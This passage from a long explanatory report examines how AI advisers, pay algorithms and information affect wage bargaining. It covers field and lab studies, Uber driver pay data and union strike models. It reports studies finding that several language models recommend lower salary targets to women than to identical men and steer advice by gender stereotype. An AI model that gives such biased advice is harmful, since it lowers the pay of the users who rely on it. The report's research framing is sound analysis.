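Cullen and colleagues explain the results with a model in which a worker doesn't know whether an employer will consider a counteroffer or withdraw its own. Suppose the worker in the running example has an offer of $64,000 and is thinking of asking for $70,000. If the employer refuses, she loses the offer and falls back on her present job, worth $60,000 to her. Asking pays on average if the chance of success, *p*, satisfies

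70,000*p* + 60,000(1 − *p*) > 64,000,

which means a chance above 40%. If she is out of work and her fallback is worth only $40,000, the chance has to be above 80%. The same encouragement can therefore be good advice for someone with a job and bad advice for someone without one. In practice the risk is usually smaller, because an employer can refuse a request and leave its offer open. Only 1.9% of participants reported any backlash.

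A laboratory experiment gives more reason for caution. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund (2018) had 292 people at Stanford bargain over wages as workers or firms. Each worker saw a suggested wage. Some workers could accept it or negotiate, while others had to negotiate every time. A failed negotiation cost both sides $5. Women with a choice negotiated when it gained them money and mostly avoided negotiations that would have lost them money. Forcing them to negotiate left them worse off. Men were no better at judging when to negotiate. A repeat of the experiment with 398 people in Pittsburgh gave similar results.

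The two studies differ in what people knew. Exley and colleagues told workers exactly what they contributed and what they would get if they didn't negotiate, so the workers had no mistaken beliefs about these for encouragement to correct. In the levels.fyi trial, the effect was larger among people who had guessed that negotiating was rarer and less successful than the screen showed (9.0 points, compared with 3.0 for the rest), though this difference is also uncertain. An adviser that tells everyone to negotiate will help people who underestimate how common and successful negotiating is, but may hurt those who have already judged their position correctly.

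Nobody has tested what would happen if all applicants got such advice at once. In Cullen and colleagues' model, employers would make high initial offers, since every worker would otherwise ask for more. The model assumes that the worker knows the most the employer would pay and can demand all of it, but few applicants know that figure. If AI advisers told everyone to ask for 10% more, employers could instead lower their opening offers to leave room for the increase.

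### Simulated markets with different pay data

A simulation can give a whole labor market new information, which is hard to do in a field trial. *Who Benefits from Salary Prediction Tools?*, a University of Michigan working paper by Kamp, Creel and Fazelpour, simulates 100 equally productive workers and five firms. Wages range from 0 to 1, where 1 equals everything the worker earns for the firm. The workers and firms are simple programs that learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. In each round, a worker can ask one firm for a specific wage, and the firm accepts if the request doesn't exceed its secret threshold. A worker whose request fails may lose her current job.

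The firms always know what their own staff earn, and a firm that shares its data can also see pay at other firms. Kamp and colleagues varied what the workers knew. In one version, workers saw only their own wage. In others, they saw pay ranges posted by firms, ranges that a prediction tool estimated from wages other workers had shared, or posted ranges in a market where the tool was also available.

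Workers who saw only their own wage typically ended up with about 20% of what they produced when half of all failed requests led to job loss, and about 40% when a quarter did. With any of the three other kinds of information, wages were usually much closer to 100%, although they varied more from run to run. Posted ranges together with the tool produced the highest wages in the riskier market, while all three kinds did about equally well in the safer one.

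The tool seems to have helped mainly by getting workers to make requests, which they did in 58% to 88% of rounds, compared with 8% to 16% when they had only posted ranges. Workers with posted ranges could still get good wages with far fewer requests, probably because those ranges were more reliable. A firm had to choose its secret threshold from the same pay figures as the range it posted, so the range was a good guide to what it would accept. A range estimated from other workers' wages could differ from the figures the firm was using.

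Kamp and colleagues then split the workers into two groups. One group started with lower wages and stopped experimenting sooner. It represented people who find it harder to search for jobs, as women do on average in some of the research the paper cites. Firms could set a different threshold for each group. In four of six versions of this market, the tool alone led to larger pay gaps than posted ranges alone, and the gaps tended to favor the group that started with higher wages. Adding the tool to posted ranges no longer significantly raised average wages.

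Part of this result follows from the assumptions. A tool that rewards experimenting will do less for workers programmed to stop experimenting early, and how much less depends on a number the researchers chose. The simulated firms also never make offers or counteroffers. The simulation is better evidence about the ranking of the information sources than about the size of any wage gain. It suggests that a worker benefits more from a figure the employer has committed to than from an AI estimate of that figure.

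### Why open pay can lower wages

Posted pay ranges help applicants compare firms. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2023) showed that openness about pay among coworkers at the same firm can have a different effect.

Suppose ten people do the same job, each worth $80,000 a year to the employer. Nine earn $66,000, and the tenth asks for $72,000. If pay is secret, agreeing costs the employer an extra $6,000 a year, and it still gains $8,000 from employing her. If pay is open and the other nine then ask for the same, agreeing costs an extra $60,000. The employer would rather lose her, and she can work this out before she asks. Open pay therefore makes the employer's refusal believable, like the commitments Schelling described. She may well be worse off than if pay were secret.

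Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson tested this using US state laws that protect workers' right to discuss their pay with coworkers. Wages fell by about 2% after states passed the laws. They fell least where individual workers already had little bargaining power. The theory predicts this, because an employer that already sets pay on its own has no strong individual bargainers to refuse.

*Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen, 2019), an earlier version of the work, studied online markets for low-skill temporary jobs. When workers could see each other's pay, wages were more equal but lower, and employers hired more people. In a field experiment, employers' profits rose by 27%.

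Open pay within a firm probably makes a capability gap matter less. An agent that could win a worker $72,000 from an employer that keeps pay secret might get her nothing extra from one that has to pay nine colleagues the same. A worker with a poor agent would also lose less, since she would earn about the same as her colleagues. Whether workers gain overall depends on how many would have been underpaid under secrecy, and by how much.

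### When employers see market pay

Employers can also lack information. *What's My Employee Worth?* (Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia, 2022) cites a survey in which 87.6% of human resources managers used salary benchmarks, which are statistics on what other firms pay for a job. The paper studies what happened when the largest US payroll company introduced an online tool that showed its clients the median salary for each job title. It compares 586 firms that got the tool with 1,419 similar firms that did not, and jobs that managers had looked up with jobs they hadn't.

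Before firms had the tool, starting salaries in the jobs they later looked up differed from the market median by an average of 19.8%, and afterward the average difference fell to 14.9%. Firms that would have paid less than the median raised their offers, and firms that would have paid more lowered them.

Average pay barely changed, falling 0.2% by one method of comparison and rising 1.7% by the other, and neither change was statistically significant. But starting pay rose by 5.0% to 6.7% in low-skill jobs such as bank teller and receptionist. Workers in these jobs also seemed more likely to stay. The share still at the firm after a year was six to seven percentage points higher, although only one of the two comparisons was statistically significant. Some employers apparently hadn't realized they were paying too little to keep their staff.

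These benchmarks describe the market, so a manager who learns that the median salary is $70,000 still doesn't know that a particular applicant would accept $60,000. In the wage model described earlier, increasingly accurate predictions of what each worker would accept eventually leave applicants worse off, so the benign results for benchmarks don't show that software that profiles individuals is harmless. The study also followed firms that gained the tool while many competitors lacked it. Its model predicts higher average pay if every firm has the benchmark, but assumes that firms compete for workers and don't use the figures to coordinate.

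If one of these firms would have offered a worker $58,000 out of ignorance, the benchmark raises her pay without her having to bargain, but it lowers her pay if she had found the rare firm that would have paid $84,000.

### Lower targets for women

Many workers will get pay information from AI advisers, which can answer the same question differently depending on who appears to be asking. Born and colleagues measured this with 86,000 queries about job negotiations. In their first study, they sent a GPT model 6,000 open-ended requests for advice from candidates who differed in age, occupation and stated gender. On average, the model recommended $2,408 more to men than to otherwise identical women.

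The second study sent 80,000 queries to four models and signaled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries to men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Born and colleagues advise against relying on the average gap of $5,820 because the models differ widely.

The advice also covered different topics for women and men. In the first study, 80% of mentions of childcare support and 69% of mentions of parental leave were in advice to women, while 89% of mentions of client engagement and 61% of mentions of stock options were in advice to men. When the four models ranked 25 negotiable terms in the second study, they ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women and stock options and relocation help higher for men. These differences closely followed 500 US adults' ratings of how strongly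 each term was associated with a traditional caregiver or breadwinner. Men can lose from this too, because the models also steered them away from caregiving, according to the Forbes contributor Kim Elsesser, cited in *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* (Wilson, 2026).

The candidates in the study had said nothing about their families or preferences. Women do place more value on flexible work on average, which could be offered in defense of the models' advice, but an average is a poor guide to one person. A woman who doesn't care about working from home could follow the advice and give up $3,000 in salary for an arrangement worth nothing to her. The defense is also weaker for salary than for benefits, since wanting flexible hours is no reason to ask for less money for the same job.

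Researchers had found related problems in older models. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) compared requests for advice written in the voice of a job candidate and of an employer. With GPT-4 Turbo, the median recommendations differed by $25,000, so two sides that consult the same model may get different ideas of a fair salary. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reported lower salary advice for women, people of color and people of Hispanic origin. Refugees mostly got lower figures too, while people described as expatriates tended to get higher ones.

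A biased adviser creates a capability gap even when everyone has the same model. A man and a woman with the same subscription may think they have equal help, but the woman starts the talks with a lower target. The employer gains from this without having a better agent or doing anything wrong. A recommendation of $68,000 looks reasonable to the woman unless she knows that a man in her position would have been told $72,000. Candidates have no record of the advice others received, while an employer can compare the pay of all its staff.

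She could ask the same question again under a man's name, but she would learn little from one comparison because the models' answers vary at random. The gaps in the second study were small to moderate relative to that variation. If the answers follow a bell curve, a single recommendation to a man would exceed one to a woman about 54% of the time with the least biased model by this measure, and about 65% of the time with the most biased. Born and colleagues needed thousands of queries to measure the gaps precisely. A user might get better advice by leaving out her name and gender and stating her priorities, but they did not test this.

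They also did not test whether people follow the advice. If a target $2,408 lower led to a salary $2,408 lower, and pay rose 3% a year, the loss would be about $27,600 over ten years. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since employers don't always grant what applicants ask for. The results apply only to the model versions tested, and companies update their models often.

### Improving a deal after the price is settled

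In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Russell Yang and Julian Nyarko of Stanford tested an AI that serves both sides of a negotiation rather than advising only one. They recruited 344 people online in January 2026 and had them negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, the first deal was final. In the other half, an AI running on GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately after the first deal, in confidence, about what else mattered to them. It then drafted a revised deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted it.

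Both sides accepted the AI's revision of their deal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. People who had the AI's help rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people without it, and considered their deals fairer. Most of the original deals covered only the price, and the AI added terms such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer.

Earlier software for improving settled deals had done much worse. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2016 study in which 163 pairs had deals that could have been better for both sides, but only 21 pairs reached a better one. Those pairs had to reopen the negotiation themselves, whereas the AI wrote a complete proposal that negotiators could accept or reject.

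People have a reason to be more candid once they have a deal. A buyer who urgently needs the domain would hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could demand more. After they agree on a price, the seller can't use the deadline to raise it without the buyer's consent. In a procurement experiment that Yang and Nyarko cite, suppliers recommended the buyer's preferred location 42% of the time before an auction fixed the price and 94% of the time afterward.

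The veto that makes people candid also protects the original split. In 73 of the 75 pairs, the AI's proposal left the price unchanged. Suppose the worker in the running example has accepted $64,000, and the AI then proposes two days a week at home, again worth $5,000 a year to her and costing the employer $1,000. The employer will agree only if it keeps its present gain of $16,000, so her salary must fall to $63,000 or less. She will agree if her salary is at least $59,000. At $61,000, each side is $2,000 better off than before.

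Even at $63,000, her total gain is at most $8,000. If she had first negotiated a salary of $70,000, she would already have gained $10,000, and the same revision could have brought her as much as $14,000. An intermediary of this kind can therefore improve a poor deal for the worker, but it can't recover what she lost to a stronger agent in the first round.

The experiment leaves some doubt about how much value the AI added. Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction rather than money, and people may have been happier partly because someone had asked what they wanted or because the AI presented its proposal as good for both sides. The buyer and seller of a domain also never have to deal with each other again, unlike a worker and an employer. An employer that sees a proposal for $61,000 and two days at home learns that the worker would probably trade salary for flexibility, even if the AI never repeats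 what she said, and could use that knowledge at her next pay review.

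## Evidence from pay-setting algorithms already in use

Knowing how to make a counteroffer doesn't help a worker whose employer won't consider one. Drivers and couriers who find work through an app see a price set by software for each job and can only accept or refuse it. Most of the public evidence about the effect on pay comes from Uber drivers. Their records show that many of them earn less per hour than they used to and that Uber keeps a larger share of expensive fares. The records don't show whether Uber tailors its offers to the lowest pay each driver would accept.

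### How an app makes an individual offer

Uber used to pay drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed percentage of the fare. In many cities it now calculates a separate offer for each trip, using an unpublished formula. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), a company representative said the inputs include base fares, expected distance and duration, demand at the destination, and surge pricing (higher prices at busy times). *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) adds the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel. It also quotes Uber's chief executive, who told investors that the company focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behavior.

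A platform could fit an offer to one driver as follows. The numbers are invented, and Uber may not work this way.

The platform has data on the route, the passenger's fare, how many drivers are free nearby, and which offers this driver has accepted and refused before. It uses this data to predict how likely she is to accept each possible payment, then offers the one that brings it the highest average gain. The table shows the calculation for a trip that costs the passenger £20.

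| Offer to the driver | Chance that she accepts | Platform's average gain if nobody else is free | Platform's average gain if another driver would leave it £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £11 | 35% | £3.15 | £6.40 |
| £12 | 60% | £4.80 | £6.80 |
| £13 | 80% | £5.60 | £6.60 |
| £14 | 90% | £5.40 | £5.90 |

If nobody else is free, the best offer is £13. If another driver could do the trip, the platform loses less from a refusal, and the best offer drops to £12. The platform might offer only £11 for the same trip to a driver whose record suggests she would almost always accept it.

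An Uber driver has to answer each offer before it expires. According to *Uber Is Finally Profitable*, she sees the destination, the estimated time and distance, and her pay, and she often has to decide quickly. If she has ten seconds, she must estimate her fuel, the traffic, her chance of finding a return passenger, and what the next offer would be in that time. She can't see what the passenger is paying, and Uber forbids her to ask.

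Finally, the platform records her answer. If she accepts £12, it has some evidence that £12 or less will be enough next time. If she refuses, it can offer a little more to her or to drivers in similar circumstances. Drivers in the study by Binns and colleagues had made about 5,800 trips each on average, so a platform can have thousands of answers from one person. She could refuse some decent offers to try to get higher ones later, but she loses a fare each time. Some drivers also suspect that refusing brings them fewer offers. One wondered, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" after turning down two trips in a row.

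Algorithmic pay-setting is still bargaining, since the platform and the driver each have a limit and the price divides the surplus between them. But only the platform can calculate how much it would gain from a different price. An app on the driver's phone could calculate her costs and recommend which trips to refuse. That would narrow the capability gap a little, but the app couldn't make a counteroffer or access the fare.

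An employer hiring for a salaried job has much less data to learn from. It may see each applicant respond to only one or two offers, so it has to predict her reservation wage mainly from other people's responses. She can also usually make a counteroffer.

### Pay records from 258 British drivers

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit representing gig workers. People in the UK can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 258 drivers did this through the nonprofit. Uber typically replied with 40 to 45 files per driver. Together the files covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

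Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023. Under this system, Uber sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The researchers compared the year before the change with the year after.

Hourly pay depends on which time counts as work. Uber counts the drive to the pickup and the trip itself. A UK employment tribunal also counted time drivers spend with the app on, waiting for an offer. The figures below are adjusted for inflation but do not subtract drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

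| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time excluded | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Waiting time included | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

The two rows imply that drivers spent about 60% of their working time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. Longer waits therefore account for most of the fall in hourly pay. An algorithm that slightly lowered every offer would mainly reduce the first row, while an excess of drivers would mainly reduce the second. Drivers who discussed the data with the researchers complained that Uber had recruited too many people. But the two causes may work together. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so spare drivers cost it almost nothing. A platform with spare drivers can also offer each of them less, as in the last column of the earlier table.

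Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues say this drop is larger than the one across the whole sample, but that would be true only if these figures, unlike those in the table, aren't adjusted for inflation.

Uber used to take a fixed 25% of the fare. Under dynamic pricing its mean share stayed at 25%, which supports Uber's claim that its share is stable, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share was largest on expensive trips, where drivers earned less per minute than on cheaper ones.

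Uber's average percentage cut can stay the same while its share of total fares rises. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £40. If Uber keeps 25% of each fare, it gets £12.50. If it keeps 10% of the first and 40% of the second, its average percentage is still 25%, but it gets £17. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. They don't say these amounts are adjusted for inflation, and UK prices rose sharply between the two periods, so the real increase is probably smaller.

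To measure how predictable pay was, the researchers trained statistical models on more than 60 facts about each trip in one year, then tested them on another year's trips. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Drivers who had learned which trips paid well might therefore have had to learn again.

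The collapse is less clear than that score suggests. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. If dynamic pricing had made all earlier data useless, these models should have failed too, so part of the problem probably lies in how the models handled particular years. Pay also became predictable again, with a model trained on 2023 trips scoring 0.89 on 2024 trips.

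Binns and colleagues state that their design can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. The volunteers may also have been unhappier with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 UK drivers. The University of Oxford nevertheless states in its press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off*, that dynamic pricing "has led to" lower earnings.

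Worker Info Exchange International is suing Uber in Amsterdam over its pay algorithm on behalf of drivers in seven countries. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Oxera, an economics firm working for the claimants, estimated that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, or £3.44 an hour after inflation. For the Netherlands, it estimated €7,500 a year since 2022. According to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026), the court filing calls Oxera's estimate preliminary, and Uber categorically rejects the allegations. The hourly loss is close to the £3.14 in the Oxford data, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because the same campaign gathered drivers for both the study and the lawsuit.

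### Three drivers in the United States

*Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026), a July article for human resources managers, credits the Oxford group and Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, with documenting "how algorithmic pay finds the minimum a worker will accept". None of the findings it reports from them measures that minimum.

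Sherman studied about 50,000 trips by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa over nine years. All three had requested their data from Uber, and GigU, an app that analyzes drivers' earnings, put them in touch with Sherman. Each had driven in the same city for at least five years, mostly giving standard and mid-priced rides, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026).

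In Uber's early years, drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar that passengers paid. Their share fell to about 60 cents after Uber cut their pay in 2019. From 2022, when Uber began to set fares and pay separately for each trip, fares kept rising while drivers' pay stayed flat. By 2026, Uber kept more than half of what passengers paid in some cities.

Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that Uber put its own average share at 21% in the third quarter of 2025. Much of the difference between 21% and 50% arises because Uber leaves out insurance and fees that it passes on to others. Benzinga's *Uber's Insurance Charges Varied by Ride Despite the Same Route and Driver* cites an industry estimate that insurance takes about 21% of a typical fare. Subtracting that from 50% leaves 29%, still well above Uber's figure, but three drivers can't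 represent a whole country. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft’s Predatory ‘Take Rates’* (2025), from NELP, a workers' rights advocacy group, cites another US estimate of 42%, up from 32% before the new pricing.

Sherman also examined the insurance charge. One driver had made 120 trips in the same car over two years between Ithaca, New York, and the Syracuse airport, a distance of about 60 miles. Uber's stated charge for insurance and operations ranged from $13.75 to $50. Sellers puts the number of trips at 100 and reports that the day, time and type of service didn't explain the differences. The charge was higher when the passenger paid more and when the driver earned less. Sellers concludes that the algorithm "is pricing workers".

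A simpler explanation is that the charge is what remains of the fare after the driver's pay and Uber's service fee. Suppose a passenger pays $150, the driver gets $90, and Uber takes a service fee of $30. The remaining $30 appears as insurance and operations. If the driver gets $80 and nothing else changes, the charge is $40. The charge would therefore rise with the fare and fall as the driver's pay rises. Sherman's result is good evidence that the charge doesn't track the cost of insuring each trip. But it covers only one driver, so it can't show that Uber pays different drivers differently.

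### Different pay for the same work

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying people different hourly amounts for much the same work, through formulas that keep changing and draw on data about each person. "Discrimination" has its economic meaning here, as in price discrimination, and doesn't require worse treatment because of race or sex. The two kinds of discrimination can overlap. If women or migrants have fewer other job options, pay based on what they would accept will be lower for them, even if the software has no record of their sex or nationality.

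Dubal is concerned with workers' security as well as the amount they are paid. A worker on an hourly wage can predict what another hour will earn her and compare her pay with a colleague's. When each job has its own price, she can do neither, and working harder or gaining experience may not raise her income. Dubal compares this to gambling against a casino, which knows the odds and wins on average.

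Salespeople on commission and waiters who rely on tips also have unpredictable incomes. But a salesperson usually knows the commission rate and can tell whether a bad month came from poor sales or a pay cut, while a driver paid by a secret formula can't. The comparison is a stronger objection to the claim that unpredictable pay is itself unfair, since some workers would accept it for higher average pay.

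The Oxford study supports the part of Dubal's argument about unpredictable pay, with the reservations above, but gives weaker support to the part about unequal pay. Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose pay rose after the change had previously earned about as much as drivers whose pay fell. But they grouped drivers by how their pay changed, so the groups would have diverged even if the differences were luck. The drivers whose pay rose also tended to accept more offers. One might expect the opposite if Uber paid the most willing drivers least, although accepting more offers also reduces unpaid waiting.

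Individual stories are uncertain in the same way. newmoney's *Surveillance wages* (2026), an article on a Greek business site, describes Nicole, who drove for Lyft at weekends to earn $200 a shift toward her mortgage. Within two months she was earning up to $50 less for the same hours, and a year later another $50 less. An algorithm might have learned that she would keep driving until she reached her target, but more drivers or fewer passengers could also have lowered her pay, and she could not have told the difference.

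Critics often extend the argument to on-demand nursing, in which an app offers nurses single shifts at hospitals and care homes. The app could tailor pay in the same way. If a hospital would pay $60 an hour and the app predicts that one nurse would accept $38 and another $45, offers matched to those predictions would differ by $56 over an eight-hour shift. Public evidence comes mostly from nurses' accounts, which can show that pay varies and that workers find it confusing, but not why two nurses saw different offers. Nurses may have more power to refuse than drivers, because fewer people are qualified to replace them and an empty shift can put patients at risk.

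### How far such tools reach ordinary jobs

Software affects most employees' pay, even though they don't get a new price for every task. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), by Wilneida Negrón, treats algorithmic pay-setting as established in app-based work. Negrón argues that in other industries, including health care, retail, logistics and construction, it takes the form of rules inside employers' scheduling, timekeeping and payroll systems and is rarely a separate tool.

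Pay-setting systems first record data such as clock-ins, breaks and productivity. Payroll software then combines the records and applies the employer's rules, which can edit hours, deduct breaks or decide who qualifies for a bonus. Outside companies may add their own data, such as a worker reliability score. The result appears on the paycheck, usually without the steps that led to it.

The losses can be substantial even if nobody predicts what a worker would accept. Suppose an employee earns $30 an hour, and the system deducts half an hour for lunch every day, even when she works through it. If she works through lunch all five days, she loses $75 that week. A negotiating agent that won her an extra dollar an hour would gain her only about $40 over a 40-hour week. To recover the lost pay, she would need her time records and someone to check them.

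These errors and harsh rules are a different problem from an employer estimating a worker's bargaining power. The memo is much better evidence that payroll software can reduce pay than that ordinary employers tailor offers to individual workers, as Uber does. Colorado has moved to restrict pay based on surveillance data, but that doesn't show how common the practice is.

The newmoney press report presents several possible ways for software to draw inferences about a job applicant. The software could treat a high credit card balance or a personal loan as a sign that she badly needs work, a "like" on a union's post as a sign of her attitude to unions, and wedding photographs as a sign that she plans to have children. An employer might then lower its offer or not make one.

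Its source is an August 2025 brief by Dubal and Negrón from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization. They examined 500 companies that develop software for managing and monitoring workers, and they describe this as the first systematic audit of that market. Negrón's memo for the Federation of American Scientists cites the same brief, so the memo and the article are not independent confirmations.

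An audit of vendors can show what products they sell, but to learn how often employers use those products to set pay, researchers would need to ask the employers or inspect their systems. In the Payscale survey mentioned earlier, 8% of respondents had used AI to recommend raises, but that figure would include recommendations based on job title and market pay as well as any based on workers' debts.

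### The platforms' reply

Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* acknowledges Uber's explanation for its new system, which is that varying its share of the fare matches the supply of drivers to demand. The argument has some merit. Suppose a trip to a remote village takes 30 minutes, and the driver will almost certainly return empty. At a flat rate of £15 for the trip, she earns £15 for an hour of driving, and many drivers would refuse. A platform that pays £24 for that trip and slightly less for trips to busy places will leave fewer passengers stranded. The Oxford data include trips on which Uber paid the driver more than the fare, which fits this explanation.

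The explanation accounts less well for Uber's larger share of expensive fares. If fares rise because drivers are scarce, drivers' pay should rise too, to attract more of them. Instead, Binns and colleagues found that drivers earned less per minute on trips with higher fares. Uber may have charged more on those trips because passengers were willing to pay more, even though plenty of drivers were available. That would still be a response to the market, but Uber would keep the gain instead of using it to attract more drivers.

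Some pay figures also favor the platforms. The Uber representative quoted by The Markup said the company had seen no effect on earnings in cities that had tried the new system for more than six months. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* reports that average gross pay per trip reached a record $15.78 in the second quarter of 2026. But pay per trip leaves out time spent waiting, where most of the British fall occurred. Uber's average fee per trip also rose by 14.0% in a year, while its median fare rose by 10.3%.

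The companies also argue that workers value flexibility. In a letter quoted in *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility* (Weil, 2026), Uber's chief legal officer wrote that people should be able to "choose work that fits the rhythms of their lives". Weil, the lead expert witness for the Massachusetts attorney general in a case against Uber and Lyft, accepts that people like this control but considers the companies' use of the argument a myth. *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites Human Rights Watch interviews with workers in ten countries, including couriers in the Gulf who cycled in extreme heat because they felt unable to refuse orders.

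Drivers could already choose their hours when Uber paid by time and distance, so the flexibility that many surely want helps justify gig work but not individual pricing. Flexibility might even increase what drivers lose from individual pricing. Suppose a driver would need £17 an hour to take a job with fixed hours but would drive for £15 because she can stop when her children come home. If every driver earns £19, she gets £4 an hour more than her minimum. An algorithm that found her minimum would pay her £15, and the platform would keep that £4, including the £2 that flexibility is worth to her.

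### Telling market pay from personal pay

Suppose two drivers are each offered a 20-minute trip at six in the evening, one for £11 and the other for £13. There may have been more free drivers near the one offered £11, or the platform may have learned that this driver accepts low offers. The two drivers couldn't tell which explanation is right even if they compared all their records, because neither can see how many others were free or what the app would have offered the other driver for the same trip.

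A fair test of whether a platform fits pay to drivers' reservation wages would hold the trip, place and time constant and change only the driver's history. If the platform does this, a driver who accepts nearly every offer should be offered less than one who refuses half of them. Both should be offered the same amount if pay follows the market.

Consumer Reports tried something similar with passengers, having 174 volunteers check prices on more than 40 routes at nearly the same moment. On the 30 routes they checked remotely, the median difference between the highest and lowest groups of prices was 50%. Uber replied in *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that prices differed because these were different trips and conditions change in real time, not because of personalization. Outsiders can't easily refute this because they don't see the conditions. A test with drivers would be open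 to the same reply and harder to arrange, because a driver can't request a particular trip.

The Oxford models are at best weak evidence about whether Uber varies pay by driver. Facts about each trip predicted pay about as well in 2024 as before dynamic pricing, so differences between drivers can't explain most of the variation in pay. But long trips pay so much more than short ones that distance and duration would predict most of the variation even if Uber cut every offer to its most willing drivers by 10%.

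A platform could pay every driver the same for a given trip and still treat drivers differently. It could offer everyone £11 for a poor trip and £16 for a good one, but send the poor trips mainly to drivers who accept them. The chief executive's remark about the right trip for the right driver could describe this kind of sorting, individually set pay, or ordinary matching.

Sherman's 2025 study used a larger dataset, with more than two million trip requests as well as completed trips, according to Newser's *After Debut of 'Upfront Pricing,' Uber Began Raking In Profits* (2025). Requests are useful because completed trips leave out every offer a driver refused. But even a complete list of offers doesn't include the platform's prediction of who would accept them.

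Uber could answer the question from its own logs, which would show how many drivers were free, who received each offer and whether a driver's past answers affected it. It could also recalculate a sample of offers with each driver's history removed and see whether the amounts changed. Outsiders have sometimes obtained internal data through the courts. Weil saw several years of evidence Massachusetts had collected from Uber and Lyft, but has published only what he said in public testimony. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that trade secrecy could not justify withholding information needed to explain algorithmic decisions. Six months later, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

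## Collective bargaining, strikes and workplace disputes

A union has several bargaining advantages over a lone driver or job applicant. It can collect offers and pay records from all its members and find patterns that none of them could find alone. It can also split the cost of expertise among them. If a negotiating agent cost $25,000, the 500 workers in the earlier example would each pay $50, and each has $20,000 a year at stake. A union can also threaten a strike, and in many countries the employer has to negotiate with it and answer some of its questions.

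No published study has tested AI negotiating agents of unequal ability in talks between a union and an employer. The nearest evidence comes from economic models of strikes, decades of strike records, court rulings on how employers may bargain, and recent contracts that mention AI.

### How a strike reveals what a company can pay

Strikes are hard to explain because both sides lose money and could have signed the same contract without striking. Many economists think the cause is private information. A company that pleads hard times may be bluffing, and the union can't tell. But a profitable company loses more from each day without production than a struggling one, so a company's plea becomes easier to believe if it endures a long strike.

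Cramton and Tracy (2002), in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, model a wage negotiation in which only the company knows *v*, what a year of each worker's labor is worth to it. The union knows the range *v* could fall in and makes the first wage demand. The company either accepts or waits before making a counteroffer, and the union infers from the length of the wait how low *v* is.

If a strike stops all production and strikers can earn *x* elsewhere, the strike ends at a wage of *x* + ½(*v* − *x*), which splits the surplus evenly. A company with a low *v* waits for a fraction (*m* − *v*)/(*m* − *x*) of the contract period before offering that wage, where *m* is the value of *v* at which a company would be equally happy to accept or refuse the first demand. The union chooses its demand, and therefore *m*, by weighing what it would gain from a rich company against the cost of a strike at a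 poor one.

In the table, *x* is $60,000, the contract lasts three years, and *v* averages $80,000. The rows differ only in how much the union knows. Workers' average income includes what they earn during strikes.

| Values the union thinks possible | Chance that the company refuses the first demand | Length of strike if *v* is $79,000 | Workers' average yearly income | Company's average yearly gain per worker |
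|---|---|---|---|---|
| $78,000 to $82,000 | 53% | 60 days | $69,520 | $9,970 |
| $75,000 to $85,000 | 57% | 91 days | $68,880 | $9,790 |
| $70,000 to $90,000 | 65% | 189 days | $68,070 | $9,310 |

If *v* is $79,000, the strike ends at a wage of $69,500 in every row. A less informed union takes longer to reach that wage, and the delay hurts both sides.

These refusal rates are far above the share of real negotiations that end in strikes, which was 13.8% in one US sample that Cramton and Tracy cite. Part of the difference comes from one-off costs of starting a dispute, such as lost customers, which halve the predicted rate even when they are only about 1% of the expected gains.

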